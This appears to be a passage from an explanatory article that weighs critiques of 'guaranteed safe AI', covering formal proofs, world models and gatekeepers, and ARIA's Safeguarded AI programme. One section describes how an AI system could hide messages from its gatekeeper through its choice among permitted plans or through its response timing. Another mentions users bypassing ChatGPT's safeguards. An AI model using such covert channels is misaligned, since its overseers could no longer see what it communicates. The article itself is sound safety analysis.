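With one step per second and a q of one in a million, (1 − q)ⁿ is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. To reach 99% for a day, q would have to be about one in nine million. The quantity 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ corresponds to δ in the earlier ε + δ bound and, as before, does not come from the proof.

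### The premises

An argument that such a certificate makes an advanced AI system safe needs five premises:

1. People can model the harms that matter.
2. The model is accurate enough, or its errors are on the safe side.
3. People can specify which effects are acceptable.
4. Someone can find the proof, and others can check it.
5. The system stays in conditions that the model covers.

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have questioned nearly all of them, Dickson in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing tool, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 researchers behind the proposal, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

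### Modelling the harm

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Ammann quotes his example of the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

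Ammann replies by limiting the proposal to domains that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. A useful model can also leave out most of the detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. However, nobody had proved a limit on the error from that simplification, and a mistake in table tennis does no harm.

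Dalrymple and colleagues argue, more boldly, that an AI system can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. But a dangerous system needs to predict only the results of the plan it has chosen, while a safety model has to cover every plan the system might propose. The system's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form no auditor can read. The argument shows that some accurate predictions are possible, but not that people can have a formal model of everything that matters.

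In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, and the dangers of near-future AI when they discuss importance. This criticism of the overall case seems fair, although Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that the two claims often come from different people. For example, a proof about a power grid does not rule out a chatbot persuading a grid engineer to hand over a password.

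### Errors on the safe side

Dickson calls the models behind any such proof "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He adds that even a perfect model would need complete data about the starting conditions, which people rarely have.

Ammann accepts that no model is perfect but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation. Like the permissive environment models described earlier, it must cover everything that can really happen and may cover more. If the tank's true heating rate is always between 1 and 3 degrees a minute, no plan that the gatekeeper passes will overheat the tank, though the gatekeeper also rejects some safe plans. For example, at a true rate of 2 degrees a minute, the rejected four-minute plan would have heated the tank to only 88 °C.

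The same reply applies to the point about starting conditions, since the gatekeeper needs only an upper limit on the temperature, not its exact value. In a chaotic system, however, this helps only for a short time. If the uncertainty doubles every day, an initial error of a tenth of a degree grows to more than 100 degrees in ten days, and the verifier can no longer rule anything out.

Someone still has to show that the true heating rate never exceeds 3 degrees a minute. If a leak leaves the tank half empty, the water may heat up twice as fast, and the three-minute plan could take it to 98 °C. Engineers can widen the range to allow for leaks, but as with the pedestrian behind the parked van, a model that allows too many possibilities makes the verifier reject every useful plan. Hatfield-Dodds considers it "risible" to claim that sound models narrow enough to be useful are feasible.

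That is too pessimistic for a tank, since engineers can measure heating rates and add a margin, but nobody has produced such a model for a society or an ecosystem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes formally guaranteed world models in its research agenda and describes them as still challenging to construct. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and the execution of commands.

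Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection to the whole design, arguing that a proof relative to a world model has "just moved" the problem, because whoever writes the proof now has to convince people that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if no model is good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then probably nothing can ensure it.

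That may be right about ensuring safety, but many measures reduce risk without ensuring safety. A relief valve on the tank reduces the harm from overheating, whatever the cause, and a tester can find a dangerous fault without a model of the world.

### Saying what is acceptable

A limit such as "below 90 °C" is easy to specify, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is not, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Engineers could instead restrict something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that searches hard for permitted plans may find one that meets the restriction and still does harm, much as the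 robot vacuum cleaner defeated the purpose of its target by emptying its own dust onto the floor.

Ammann responds that engineers can specify less. They can list the states that a system must not enter in a particular setting, without defining everything people value. They can also require only that a simple backup controller could still recover the system, as in the Simplex design. AI tools can help by generating surprising cases that a draft specification permits, and outsiders can dispute the resulting specification.

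This makes the task manageable but reduces coverage. An AI system that keeps the tank below 90 °C may still drain it into a river. The definition of guaranteed safe AI would not necessarily rule this out, because it requires the world model to cover only effects relevant to the specification. If the specification doesn't mention the river, the model may omit it.

### Finding and checking the proof

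Hatfield-Dodds objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the proposal does not require proofs about such models. In the gatekeeper design, the AI system must supply a proof about its plan, and the gatekeeper checks the proof.

Finding that proof may still be hard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents, as its title indicates, an impossibility theorem for gatekeepers. Such a theorem means that some safe programs will never receive a certificate. A gatekeeper can still accept only what comes with a valid proof, though it may reject something useful.

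Progress in AI has supported this premise more than any other. ARIA, a British research funding agency, stated in its call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. It also cited a test with 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and that a proof checker needs only about 300 lines of Python. The Signal proofs of November 2026 went much further than these results.

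Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he thought it would transform the writing of models and specifications only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected ordinary AI assistants to draft models, suggest changes and find counterexamples while people audited the results. Judging by how often AI models wrote correct specifications for Codeforces problems, this help seems real but needs checking, though those problems did not involve the physical world.

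Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the one in front of them. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. Using these measures adds the hardware and its maker to the trusted computing base.

Another worry is that an AI system might hide messages in safe plans. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the choice among them can convey 10 bits. At one plan a minute, that is 1,800 bytes a day, about a page of text. Ammann suggests also proving that the solution is unique. The AI system can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has provably unique answers, and another noted that the time the system takes to reply could also carry information. Engineers could restrict the plans for a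 tank to a few settings, but uniqueness seems unachievable for an essay or a new drug.

### Estimates and guarantees

Dickson argues that any failure rate given for a real system is an estimate. In his view, advocates want proofs that the rate is zero, which no engineered system in the physical world has ever had.

Ammann calls this a false choice and distinguishes several kinds of proof. One kind establishes a plain fact, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time. Another establishes a limit, such as a probability of at most 1% that a component exceeds 15 °C. A weaker kind shows only that a calculation would approach a correct limit if it ran long enough, so its current figure may be wrong.

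Both descriptions fit the 1% limit. It is a theorem about the model, but as a claim about the actual component it depends on probabilities estimated from data and on the model being right. If there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, the limit for the actual component is about 6%. Dickson is right that the proof does not turn the estimate into a certainty, but it does establish that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, which an ordinary estimate does not.

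### Staying within the model

Dalrymple and colleagues expect that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so they assume that conditions will change. They propose runtime monitors and backup controllers like those described earlier, as well as certificates that expire. If nobody verifies the system again before its certificate expires, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

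Dickson thinks that guarantees will cover only short periods. This may matter less than it appears to, because short guarantees can be renewed. Suppose the tank's gatekeeper approves one minute of heating at a time, and only if turning the heater off afterwards would keep the tank below 90 °C. At 86 °C, it allows another minute at full power, because the temperature can reach at most 89 °C. At 88 °C, it refuses. Repeating this check every minute protects the tank as long as the model remains accurate. The method requires a safe fallback, such as turning the heater off, and some systems don't have one.

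Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless" if people really had a guarantee. This would be correct if the guarantee were unconditional, but a conditional guarantee makes monitoring more useful, because engineers can learn from the proof which conditions to watch. The objection is a reasonable criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests that the conditions have already been met.

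### An easy case and a hard one

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA to order, which could supply a customer with parts of a dangerous virus. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that verifies that the risk of harmful uses of a given DNA sequence is below a conservative limit. The system's world model would have to describe how molecular structures relate to disease.

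Hatfield-Dodds says that this kind of proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dickson similarly objects that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, most of them far more complicated.

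The advocates have given two different replies. Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's article, says that the 2023 paper never proposed deciding automatically which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That is a specification of the machine's behaviour, and much of it could be verified today. The board would have to supply the knowledge of biology. A laboratory that wants a sequence nobody has made before would have to wait for the board's approval, and if the board approves a dangerous one, the machine will make it and still meet the specification.

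Ammann proposes a narrow biological model. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it may be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 200 nanometres across, and show that no pair lets the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, that would require 90,000 comparisons rather than a simulation of the whole body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that it is too hard at present. It covers only one kind of harm, so it would pass a virus that kills wheat or a gene that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

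| | Heater for a known tank | DNA machine with a permitted list | Screening DNA orders for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to prove | The tank stays below 90 °C | The machine makes only listed sequences | Nobody can use the sequence to cause harm |
| What the model must describe | Heating rates, sensor errors | The machine's software, hardware and protection against tampering | Molecular biology, living bodies, customers' intentions |
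| How to check the model | Measure this tank | Inspect and attack the machine | No known method covers all of it |
| Effect of a cautious model | Slower heating | New sequences wait for approval | May reject most useful orders |

The guarantee in the first column covers a small part of the world, and the one in the second mostly covers a machine's behaviour. Only the guarantee in the third would establish that DNA synthesis is safe in the sense people mean.

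### What ARIA set out to do, and what it funds now

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which wrote the call for proposals above. Dalrymple designed it and Ammann now directs it, so ARIA's account of the programme's prospects comes from people committed to the approach.

The original plan for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the programme's web page still gave its aim as developing "the safety standards we need for transformational AI".

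In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid £18 million for specialised machine learning. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough. The money went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

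The programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in October 2026, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk systems openly. This matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to pass through it. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

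Work on world models continues. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, 15 of them active. These projects were developing languages for describing uncertain systems and soundly overapproximating them. A team working on medicine supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. The earlier projects on physical systems were also allowed to run to their scheduled end.

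The new money, however, goes to software. By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still invited proposals for components with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". Teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. The programme ends in late 2027.

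The projects include attackers because, as the call for proposals acknowledges, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions about the trusted computing base may fail in use. The projects exclude social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. The call estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

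These projects seek guarantees about software behaviour. Proving that a firewall between two power stations blocks every message its rules forbid is valuable, but it does not show that the electricity supply will continue. The results for seL4, Signal and the programs in the 12,504-task test are also valuable but limited to software behaviour. The proof by Loos and colleagues covers physical events, showing that cars do not collide if they move and brake as its equations describe. ARIA has not reported a comparable certificate for the effects of an advanced AI system on an open environment.

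### What the two sides disagree about

Critics and advocates agree that a proof is relative to a model. Ammann says this explicitly and denies that the approach promises complete safety or solves every risk from AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as part of a portfolio of methods. Both value monitoring and better-verified software.

The two sides disagree about how good world models can become. Hatfield-Dodds called the guaranteed safe AI agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers. Another commenter thought this unfair because the proposal was less than a year old and researchers had not promised major projects so soon. Nearly two years later, AI writes proofs far better than either side could show then, but the harder question of whether anyone can build sound and useful models of complex surroundings has been tested much less. ARIA's change of direction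 makes a large demonstration on physical systems less likely before the programme ends.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare guarantees based on world models with testing. They point out that OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also draw a parallel with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Models did make bridges safer, but engineers had decades of collapses to help them correct those models.

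Tegmark would go further and replace neural networks with verified programs wherever possible, but some knowledge is hard to write as a program. The Singapore Consensus notes that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at such tasks, so he thinks people will continue to use it and need another way to manage the risk. He adds that limiting an AI tool to answering questions offers little protection, because anyone can write a loop that prompts it for the next action and carries that action out.

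The realistic alternative for the tank is a conventional controller with a fixed temperature limit. A gatekeeper could enforce the same limit while an AI system finds cheaper ways to run the heater. No gatekeeper with a credible world model exists for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, but its developer can test, monitor or restrict it, or decide not to release it.
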